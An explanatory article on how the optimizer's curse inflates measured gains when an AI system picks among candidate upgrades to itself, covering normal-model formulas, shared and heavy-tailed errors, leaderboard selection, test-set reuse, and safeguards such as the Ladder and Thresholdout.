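# The optimizer's curse when an AI selects among many candidate upgrades to itself

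## What is the optimizer's curse, and why does it affect an AI choosing its own upgrades?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that arises when someone compares several options using imperfect estimates and picks the one that looks best. The estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), written for business analysts, who rank projects by estimated value, recommend the top one, and then find that the chosen projects tend to disappoint.

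The optimizer's curse now matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems improve themselves by producing modified versions, testing each on a limited number of tasks and keeping the one with the best score. That score tends to overstate the version's ability because selection favors versions that were lucky on the tests. The system's records can therefore show steady progress while its real ability stays the same or declines.

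### The propose, score and keep loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, built one of the simpler versions. They had small open Qwen language models sort questions into 50 types, such as questions that ask for a date or for a person. The model follows a written instruction, which starts as "Classify the question." In each round, the model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and it writes four new instructions. It then answers a set of test questions under each new instruction. The highest-scoring one replaces the current instruction only if it scores better.

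Other systems run the same three steps on other parts of themselves. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) applies them to an agent's harness, the software around a language model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A modified harness that passes some initial checks is run repeatedly on a development set, and it replaces the old one if its overall pass rate is higher than the baseline's. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights, tries the edits on practice problems and submits only those that work. The paper reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on problems the model never saw, which is the right kind of figure to report because the practice scores were used to choose the edits.

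Some definitions make the problem exact. Each proposed change is a *candidate*, and the current version, which a candidate would replace, is the *incumbent*. The test questions whose scores decide the matter form the *selection set*, and the number of candidates scored before one is chosen is the *search breadth*, K, which is four in Hu and Tang's loop. A candidate's *true gain* is its accuracy minus the incumbent's over all questions of the relevant kind, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Its *measured gain* is the same difference on the n questions of the selection set:

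measured gain = (questions the candidate gets right − questions the incumbent gets right) / n

The *overstatement* is the measured gain minus the true gain. To estimate it, an experimenter needs a *held-out set* of questions that were not used to propose or choose candidates. Hu and Tang set aside 600 such questions per task, enough to estimate a true gain with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

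Suppose the selection set has 16 questions, each worth 6.25 points. A candidate that corrects three of the incumbent's mistakes but gets one question wrong that the incumbent got right shows a gain of 12.5 points. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gain. A different draw of 16 questions could easily have shown a loss. The standard deviation of the error in the measured gain is the *evaluation noise*, e. It equals √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v is the variance that a single question contributes, which depends mainly on how often the two versions disagree. In Hu and Tang's runs, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2, which gives noise of 4 to 11 points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

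On freshly drawn questions, though, the measured gain of any one candidate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero over many draws. Bias arises when the AI uses these measurements to choose among candidates.

### Why unbiased estimates have a biased maximum

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's first example, in which three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so every estimate is unbiased. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error because the option is worth zero.

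Suppose an AI tests three rewrites of itself that are on balance exactly as good as the current version, and each measured gain has independent noise of 8 points. Each estimate has an even chance of falling below the truth, but the highest falls below it only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. Picking the highest estimate therefore selects the one with the most favorable error. The selected rewrite will show a gain of nearly 7 points on average, although its true gain is zero. This average rises with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

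The optimizer's curse does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. Let C be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best, which may be the same option. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is at most B's. So C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. Which option is B does not depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero. C's error must therefore average zero or more, and it averages exactly zero only if the noise never puts an option other than B on top.

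How large the bias is depends on how far apart the options really lie. Smith and Winkler also worked out the case of three options spaced at equal distances, but an error in their simulation made the published figures much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, gave the following values, with distances and overestimates both in standard deviations of the noise:

| Distance between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
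|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a distance of one, less than half the correct figure. Even when the analyst picks the right option nearly three times in four, the winner's estimate is too high by about half a standard deviation. Self-upgrading systems with small selection sets operate in roughly this range. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs, the true gains of rewrites within a task had a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 9 points, about the same as the noise from 16 questions.

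### When does an optimistic estimate become a bad decision?

A biased estimate can still lead to a good choice. Gelman (2026), a statistician who reached the same result independently, stresses in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the person choosing is not making bad decisions. The mistake is to take the chosen option's estimate at face value. If every estimate is equally noisy, nothing else distinguishes the options, and the chooser has to take one of them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

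When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate can be worse than one with a lower estimate. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. Something similar can happen among candidate upgrades. A rewrite that changes many of the model's answers has a noisier measured gain than one that changes few, so sweeping changes are more likely to win by luck. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which pulls high estimates down towards what one expected beforehand, can reverse such a ranking.

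The other difference is that an AI system can always keep the incumbent instead of adopting a candidate. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, adopts the best-scoring candidate whenever its measured gain is above zero. Under this rule, optimism does cause wrong decisions, and it can do so even with a single candidate per round. Hu and Tang consider a candidate whose true gain is negative by exactly one unit of noise. If that unit is 5 points, the candidate would make the system 5 points worse, yet it passes the test about 16% of the time. The measurement error averages zero over all tests, but about 1.53 units, or 7.6 points, over the tests the candidate passes. So when the system adopts this candidate, it records an average improvement of about 2.6 points. Adopting a candidate that does not truly improve on the incumbent is called a *false commit*.

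### Oil leases and disappointed managers

The idea behind the optimizer's curse is older than its name. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published a paper arguing that winning bids for oil leases were too high to leave a decent profit. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, Arco had won everything it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. The firm that wins a lease tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil in the ground, a problem called the *winner's curse*. The economist Thaler (1988) recommends showing it to students by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

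Harrison and March came closer to the present problem in 1984, when they wrote about *postdecision surprise*, the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision-maker estimated. Their problem doesn't involve an auction. Smith and Winkler cite both papers, and also a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects.

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have much the same mathematics. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one item, each with some error, and the bidder who overestimates it most wins and tends to overpay. In the optimizer's curse, a single chooser estimates the values of many options and tends to pick one it has overestimated. An AI system that scores its own candidate upgrades faces the optimizer's curse, since it has no rival bidders and doesn't pay more when its estimates are higher.

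Recent papers ignore the distinction. Hu and Tang use "winner's curse" in their title but call the equation for the size of the effect "the optimizer's curse". *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies "winner's curse" to a decision-maker who runs a randomized experiment and deploys the treatment that did best, again without an auction. In writing about self-improving AI, the two terms can safely be treated as synonyms.

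### What is special about upgrades to oneself

Smith and Winkler's three options were unrelated. The candidates in a self-improvement loop are variants of one text or program, all compared with the same incumbent on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared, which weakens the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is on average half a point above the truth. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is on average correct, because neither estimate is ever higher than the other.

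Hu and Tang's candidates fall between these cases: 44 to 60% of the noise variance was specific to the individual candidate, and the rest was common to all of them. The common noise doesn't affect the choice among the four candidates, but it does affect whether any of them should replace the incumbent. If the sixteen questions happen to suit the incumbent badly, all four rewrites look like improvements. These errors average out over rounds if each round uses fresh questions.

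Most systems reuse their test questions. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter test for adopting changes, reports that agents that edit their own system prompts usually test every round on the same small set of questions and keep whichever version scores higher. In effect, the agent runs one significance test per round without correcting for the number of tests. New labelled questions every round would solve this, but an agent rarely has a supply of them. Reuse also means that, after the first adoption, every later candidate has to compete with a score that luck has probably raised, because the incumbent was chosen for scoring well on the same questions.

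Each upgrade the system adopts also changes what it will propose next. Hu and Tang's models began with a one-sentence instruction that was easy to improve, and on the question-sorting task 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites improved it. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction, depending on the setting. From then on, most candidates are harmful, so a high score is more likely to be luck than it was at the start.

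In these experiments, the evolving instruction governs only how the model answers questions. The model writes its proposals under a separate, fixed prompt, so adopting a bad instruction gives later rewrites a worse starting point but doesn't affect the model's ability to write them. If a system instead edits its own weights, and the edited model carries out the next round of editing, a bad change adopted because of a lucky score may also damage its ability to propose good ones.

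AI systems have one advantage over an oil company, which learns what a lease was worth only after drilling. An AI can estimate the true gain from a software change immediately by running both versions on questions that were not used in the selection. Hu and Tang did this on a second task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, with 16 selection questions and greedy acceptance. Over eight runs, the score on the selection set rose by an average of 12.5 points, but accuracy on the 600 held-out messages ended 0.6 points below where it started, with a standard error of 0.7.

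## How does the overstatement grow with the number of candidates?

Hu and Tang's loop scores four candidates per round. A system with a bigger computing budget could score hundreds or thousands, and the more it scores, the more noise will inflate the luckiest one's score. How fast the overstatement grows depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ. A standard statistical model uses these two quantities to give formulas for the overstatement and the real improvement that comes with it.

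### The normal model

In the model, the candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ, the *proposal mean*, and standard deviation s, the *proposal spread*. If μ is 0 and s is 2 points, the average candidate is as good as the incumbent, and about two thirds of candidates are within 2 points of it. The test adds an error to each true gain. These errors are also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation e, the evaluation noise, and they are independent of each other and of the true gains.

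measured gain = true gain + error

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the measured gains are normal with mean μ and standard deviation √(s² + e²). The next step is to find the average of the highest of K such numbers. Let κ be the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling gives

average measured gain of the winner = μ + κ√(s² + e²)

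Some of this is real and some is luck. The covariance between true and measured gain is s², because the error has nothing to do with the true gain, and the variance of the measured gain is s² + e². So if a candidate scores some distance above μ, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that distance is real on average, and the rest is error. With normal distributions this fraction is the same at every score. It is also the same for the winner as for any other candidate with that score, because the other candidates' scores contain no information about the winner's error. Competition only determines how high the winning score is. Multiplying the winner's distance above μ by the two fractions gives

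average true gain of the winner = μ + κs² / √(s² + e²)

average overstatement = κe² / √(s² + e²)

If the test has no noise, the overstatement is zero. If the candidates are all equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is κe, so three equal rewrites and a noise of 8 points produce an apparent gain of nearly 7 points. The proposal mean does not appear in the last formula, so a batch of bad proposals has the same overstatement as a batch of good ones. These results describe the average over all top-scoring candidates, whether or not the system adopts them. Among adopted candidates, the average overstatement is larger if most proposals are harmful, because greedy acceptance then rejects the top scorers that were unlucky on the test.

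The factor κ grows very slowly:

| Candidates (K) | κ | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The last column is a common shortcut for κ, and it is too high throughout. It approximates the level that one draw in K should exceed. For large x, the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds x is roughly e^(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π). Ignoring the divisor and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/K gives x = √(2 ln K), which is too high. For ten candidates this level is 2.15, and a single draw exceeds it only 1.6% of the time, not 10%. Even the best of ten exceeds it in only about one batch in seven. Hu and Tang point out that for their four candidates the shortcut gives 1.67, when the correct value is 1.03. The shortcut is 39% too high at ten candidates and still 11% too high at 10,000.

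### A worked example

Suppose the selection set has 100 questions, and each contributes a variance of 0.1 to the difference between candidate and incumbent, which is about what happens if the two disagree on one question in ten. The evaluation noise is then √(0.1/100), or 3.16 points. Let the proposal mean be zero and the proposal spread 2 points. Then s² + e² is 4 + 10 = 14, and its square root is 3.74. The averages for the winner, in points, are:

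| Candidates (K) | Measured gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 10.3 |

In every row, the true gain is 4/14 of the measured gain, or about 29%. The number of candidates doesn't change this fraction.

The true gain also grows with K, in fixed proportion to the overstatement. Both are 2.5 times as large with 10,000 candidates as with ten. In this model, an extra candidate always helps a little on average, so a growing gap between a system's recorded and real ability doesn't mean that the search has stopped working. But the records exaggerate how much the search helps. Between the first and last rows, the extra 9,990 candidates raise the measured gain by 8.6 points and the true gain by only 2.5.

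The returns also diminish quickly. Moving from 100 candidates to 1,000 takes another 90,000 graded answers and adds 0.8 points of true gain.

Noise also lowers the true gain of the chosen candidate, which the overstatement doesn't measure. With a perfect test, the system would always pick the truly best candidate, whose true gain averages κs, or 3.1 points with ten candidates and 7.7 points with 10,000. With the noisy test, the average true gain is 53% of this in both cases. Lengthening the test from 100 to 400 questions recovers part of the loss. With ten candidates, it raises the true gain from 1.6 to 2.4 points and reduces the overstatement from 4.1 to 1.5. But longer tests and more candidates draw on the same computing budget, and how to divide it is a separate problem.

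I trust the bottom row of the table least. It depends on candidates nearly four standard deviations better than average, which a bell curve guarantees will turn up if the system tries often enough. But a system that rewrites a short instruction may run out of good rewrites. The true gain would then level off, while the measured gain would keep rising because each extra candidate is another chance at a lucky score. The distribution of true gains can also be lopsided, as Hu and Tang found when an occasional rewrite was disastrous. Disasters increase the spread s without improving the winner, so the formula overestimates the winner's true gain.

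### Errors that all candidates share

The formulas above assume that the candidates' errors are independent. In a self-improvement loop the errors are partly shared, because every measured gain subtracts the same incumbent score. Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that even if all the models' scores are independent and equally noisy, any two candidates' leads over a common rival have a correlation of one half. This is because half of the variance in each lead comes from the rival's score.

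The shared part of the error can't affect which candidate wins, so Hu and Tang use only the individual part in their formulas for the true gain and the overstatement.

Suppose half the noise variance in the worked example is shared, which is close to what Hu and Tang measured. The individual variance is then 5 instead of 10, and √(s² + e²) becomes √9 = 3. With ten candidates, the winner's true gain rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points and the overstatement falls from 4.1 to 2.6. The test ranks the candidates better than it would if all the noise were individual.

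The shared error still adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, to every measured gain in the round, including the winner's.

### Near-duplicate candidates

A language model that writes 100 versions of one instruction will probably repeat itself. Suppose its 100 candidates are ten different ideas, each paraphrased ten times, and that paraphrases of an idea get the same questions right. The search breadth is then effectively 10, even though the system runs 100 tests. In the worked example, the overstatement would fall from 6.7 points to 4.1, but the true gain would also fall, from 2.7 points to 1.6.

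Similarity between candidates can help or hurt selection. If their errors are alike but their true gains differ, the test ranks them more accurately. If their true gains are alike too, choosing the best one brings less benefit.

Yang and Chen quantify the effective search breadth for a related problem. A company privately tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score, and an outsider wants to know whether its lead over a competitor is evidence that any of the versions is truly better. The more versions the company tested, the larger the lead must be to count as evidence. For 27 versions, they found that the required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how strongly the 27 were correlated.

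If the candidates are equally good and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average overstatement, measured in standard deviations of the error, falls from κ (its value for independent errors) to κ√(1 − r). For 27 candidates with a correlation of 0.56, one of the values Yang and Chen use as an illustration, it falls from 2.0 to 1.3, about the same as for seven independent candidates.

The average correlation between candidates can be misleading. If a batch contains many near-copies and one quite different candidate, the average is high, but the different candidate still gives selection a second real chance to find a lucky score. Yang and Chen therefore base their calculation on the lowest correlation between any two candidates.

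It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Pooling all the questions gave a typical correlation of 0.90 between variants, but the correlation was only 0.46 on the score they were studying, the plain average of the two accuracies. GSM8K is smaller and therefore noisier, yet it counts for half of the average, so it contributed 91% of the score's variance. The variants also agreed much less on it. A self-improving system that averages its results over several task suites has the same problem, because the smallest suite may contribute most of the noise in the average.

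Even the 0.46 correlation depends on a choice about what to treat as random. It comes from treating the individual questions as a random sample. When Yang and Chen treated the 57 MMLU subjects as the random sample instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Under a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare. About one draw in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and practically none are more than eight above it. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values turn up regularly.

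Suppose the score in the worked example is a speed-up, which, unlike an accuracy, has no upper limit. The numbers are the same, except that one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault in the timer, which adds a spurious bonus of at least 30 points and sometimes many thousands. With ten candidates the fault hardly ever occurs, and the winner's true gain still averages 1.6 points. With 100 it averages 2.4, compared with 2.7 without the fault. With 1,000, at least one candidate has the fault 63% of the time, and the bonus then makes such a candidate win, whatever its quality. The average true gain falls to 1.3 points. With 10,000, a faulty measurement nearly always wins, and the average true gain is about zero. Widening the search therefore raises the true gain at first and then erases it, while the recorded improvement keeps rising.

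Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Most of the paper is about training language models against a learned model of human preferences, but one theorem deals with plain selection. Each option has a true value and an error, and the selector sees only their sum. Consider all options whose score exceeds some threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. The average true value of these options falls back to the average of all options if four conditions hold:

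- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is very large, the reason is almost always that one of them is very large by itself.
- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that the true value exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error does, goes to zero as t grows.

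Conversely, they prove that if the error has a thin enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and the true values have no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

The difference depends on the most likely cause of a very high score. With normal errors, a score of 15 points most likely comes from a candidate that is both rather good and rather lucky, since quality or luck alone would have to be far more extreme to produce it. Requiring a higher score therefore selects for both. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely cause is a single enormous error, which is unrelated to the candidate's quality.

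The theorems are about selection above a threshold, but the result also holds for the best of K candidates. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random candidate that scored above it, so the runner-up's score acts as a threshold, and it rises without limit as K grows. The winner's true gain then approaches the proposal mean μ. If the average proposal makes the system worse, which is common after the first round, a very wide search with heavy-tailed errors ends up picking harmful changes.

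If an AI selects its own upgrades by their accuracy on a fixed set of questions, the chance error can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the measured gain is an average of terms that are each −1, 0 or 1. Averages of many such terms are close to normal. Heavy-tailed error is a greater danger if the score has no ceiling, like a speed-up or a profit, or if a rare candidate can exploit a flaw in the scoring. The error from such a flaw also doesn't shrink when the test gets longer.

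The available evidence on tails comes from a different kind of score. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that rate the quality of text. One model's ratings of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. Its ratings of random strings of text fragments were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for texts with extreme ratings but found only modest ones. They conclude that the ratings are consistent with thin tails, which suggests thin-tailed errors, though they could not search all possible texts.

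I find the condition that errors be independent of true value more worrying than the tails of the error distribution. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every error is normal or zero and the scores are unbiased at every true value, yet selection still fails. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The test measures options with true values outside the range −1 to 1 exactly, and measures the mediocre options in between with normal error of standard deviation 2. True values above 6 occur only about once in a billion draws, so a score above 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error. However high the threshold, the typical winner has a true value of at most 1.

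Something like this could affect upgrades if the modest changes had the noisiest scores. Kwa and colleagues think that errors do depend on true value in practice. They suggest this as a reason why quality eventually declined in earlier experiments that optimized text against small rating models, even though the ratings they examined had thin tails.

### Selection among private versions on a public leaderboard

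The best-known recent case of selection among many versions of a model involves companies rather than a self-improving AI. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and released only one. Over three months in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested ten in the same period.

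Singh and colleagues didn't have the private scores, so they estimated the advantage with a simulation and a live experiment. The paper gives inconsistent results for the simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. In the live experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

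LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. It also argues that an arbitrary choice for the spread of scores determined the result of the paper's simulation. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes raised the score by only about 11 points, and LMArena says this bias disappears as new votes come in.

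The normal model helps to sort out this disagreement. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators complain that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with measurement error. In the terms used here, its result is κ√(s² + e²), which doesn't separate the true gain from the overstatement. The criticism is fair, because if a company tests 27 versions and releases one that is really better, the higher score is deserved. The operators also say that finding the best version is part of what a benchmark is for.

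Their point about overlapping intervals is much weaker. Choosing the highest score favors versions that benefited from noise, so the winner's score can be overstated even when the scores differ only by noise. The intervals for the identical copies extend about 21 points on either side. If these are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the top score among 27 equally good versions would be a little over 20 points too high on average. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would take several times as many votes. The two sides may disagree more about how many votes a version has received by the time a company chooses it than about the statistics.

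New votes help because they act as a held-out set. The operators said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. But adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias, while leaving the old votes out would remove it.

In their first public reply, the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison made a different objection on his blog, that this rule does not stop a company from releasing whichever version scored highest and withdrawing the rest. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, which has submitted models to the site.

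Yang and Chen looked for the same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. They examined 394 cases in which a model from one provider ranked directly above a model from another. The lead was larger than ordinary noise could explain in only three, even before allowing for private versions. One of the three was the top model's lead. By their basic calculation, that lead would still be evidence that the model was better even if the company that made it had tried 27 private versions, provided every two versions had a correlation of at least 0.69. At correlations of 0.42 and 0.56, the limit would be between 13 and 17 versions. Nobody outside the company knows how many versions it tried or how correlated they were.

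Their method covers only a set of versions that the developer chose before any testing. A self-improving system usually produces its candidates after seeing how earlier versions did on the same questions, so the method doesn't cover them.

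## What happens when the same tests are reused round after round?

The formulas for the best of K candidates describe a single round, but a self-improving system goes through many. If each round uses new questions, the incumbent's score on each new set is unbiased, though harmful changes can still build up. Reusing the same questions lets luck accumulate in the incumbent's score, in the worst case much faster than the single-round formulas predict.

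### Drift under fresh tests

Hu and Tang analyze a loop that draws new questions every round. Every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same small amount, so the proposal mean μ is negative and the proposal spread s is zero. Greedy acceptance still adopts the top scorer whenever the error in its score is favorable enough to outweigh the loss. If this happens with probability p, the system loses |μ|p points per round on average, even though every adopted change is recorded as an improvement.

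Suppose each candidate is 1 point worse than the incumbent and the test has 100 questions, with independent errors of 3.16 points as in the earlier example. A single candidate appears better 38% of the time. With ten candidates, at least one appears better 99% of the time, so the system loses about a point in every round while recording an average gain of 3.9. After 20 rounds, the recorded gains add up to about 77 points, but the system is 20 points worse. Longer tests reduce the problem slowly. With 1,600 questions and ten such candidates, the system still adopts a worse candidate in 66% of rounds.

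More candidates speed up the decline here because the candidates don't really differ in quality. Hu and Tang compare this to population genetics, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. If the candidates do differ in quality, selection can outweigh the harm. In this example, a spread of about 1.5 points among proposals is enough for the average winner to match the incumbent.

Hu and Tang also tested single decisions on rewrites from their actual runs, drawing new questions for each decision. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points (interval 0.03 to 0.82). With 128 questions, the average decision raised accuracy by 0.50 points.

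Fresh tests at least make the decline visible. Each round scores the incumbent on questions that played no part in choosing it, so that score is unbiased. In the example, it would fall by 20 points over 20 rounds, far more than the roughly 5 points of noise in a 100-question score. On a reused test, greedy acceptance can only push the incumbent's score up, which hides the decline.

### Why reuse breaks the usual guarantee

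When k candidates are fixed in advance and scored on the same n questions, a standard result shows that the chance of at least one score being off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 candidates and 4,000 questions, all the scores are within about 3.6 points of the truth with 95% confidence. This margin grows only with the square root of log k.

This guarantee requires that nobody used the scores to design the candidates. In a self-improvement loop, the second round's candidates are rewrites of an incumbent that won on the same questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this situation, in which each step of an analysis may depend on the results of earlier steps on the same data. Each step might be reliable on a fresh sample, but the sample is no longer fresh for a step that depends on earlier results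 from it.

Luck can also add up across changes. Suppose 20 edits each alter a model's answers to a different five of the 100 selection questions, and each altered answer is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Every edit has a true gain of zero. If a system scores all 20 and adopts only the best one, its measured gain averages 3.9 points. If it instead takes them one at a time and keeps each edit that raises the score, its measured gain averages nearly 19 points.

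### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how fast false gains can grow when someone sets out to produce them. Their setting is a competition on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit lists of predicted labels and receive a score against hidden ones. For yes-or-no labels, the attack has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
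3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list's accuracy on n labels has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so a kept list is right on any one question with an average probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. When n is 4,000, that edge is only 0.6 percentage points, but about k/2 lists vote. The expected surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only in proportion to √k. When k is small compared with n, the majority is right with probability of about 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n).

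With 4,000 hidden labels, the apparent accuracies are as follows:

| Random lists submitted (k) | Best single list | Majority vote of kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

The true accuracy stays at 50%. The best single list's score improves with √(log k), as in a one-round choice, and the majority vote's score improves roughly with √k. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The resulting submission had a public score far above chance but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, does not prevent the attack, which needs scores accurate only to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels.

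An analyst can overfit a reused test set without meaning to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst whose data had 10,000 random attributes per point and random labels, so the attributes had no real power to predict the labels. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and the holdout set, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, which had 10,000 points each, but 50% on new data. A self-improving system that merges the apparently useful parts of many candidates could make the same mistake.

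### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose giving contestants less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a margin η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant doesn't learn whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

The proof relies on counting the possible histories of the published score. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by steps of about η only about 1/η times, and everything a contestant has learned can be reconstructed from which submissions raised the score and to what value. There are few enough such histories for the ordinary guarantee to cover every submission in all of them. With a suitable margin, the published score stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy among the k submissions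 so far, with high probability. This holds however the contestant chooses the submissions, provided the labels are a random sample and the contestant learns about them only through the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k/n), and they leave open the gap between the two bounds.

Blum and Hardt's bound on the Ladder's error is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of more than 20 points at 95% confidence, whatever the margin. The Ladder does much better in practice. When they tested it against a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to it, its error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random lists.

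That experiment used a variant of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, requiring a submission to beat the best earlier one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it ignores both the number of submissions and their dependence on earlier scores. They also reran a real photo-rating competition with this variant and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

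Greedy acceptance resembles a Ladder with no margin. Its score can rise as many times as there are questions, so the counting argument gives no useful limit. Running several searches in parallel also weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for a contestant with M accounts in which the labels needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to M. An AI that runs M separate lines of upgrades, each with its own incumbent, is in the same position.

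### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues protect the test data with a program they call Thresholdout. The developer can use one data set, the training set, freely. Only the program can read the other, the holdout. When the developer asks for a candidate's accuracy, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the candidate's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two are closer than a threshold T, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the training accuracy.
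3. Otherwise it reports the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and subtracts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the training score was about right. In step 3 the noise hides the influence of any single question. This makes the program *differentially private*, a property that computer scientists devised to protect personal data. Changing one data point barely changes the probability of any answer the program gives. Since the answers barely depend on any one question, the developer has little to overfit.

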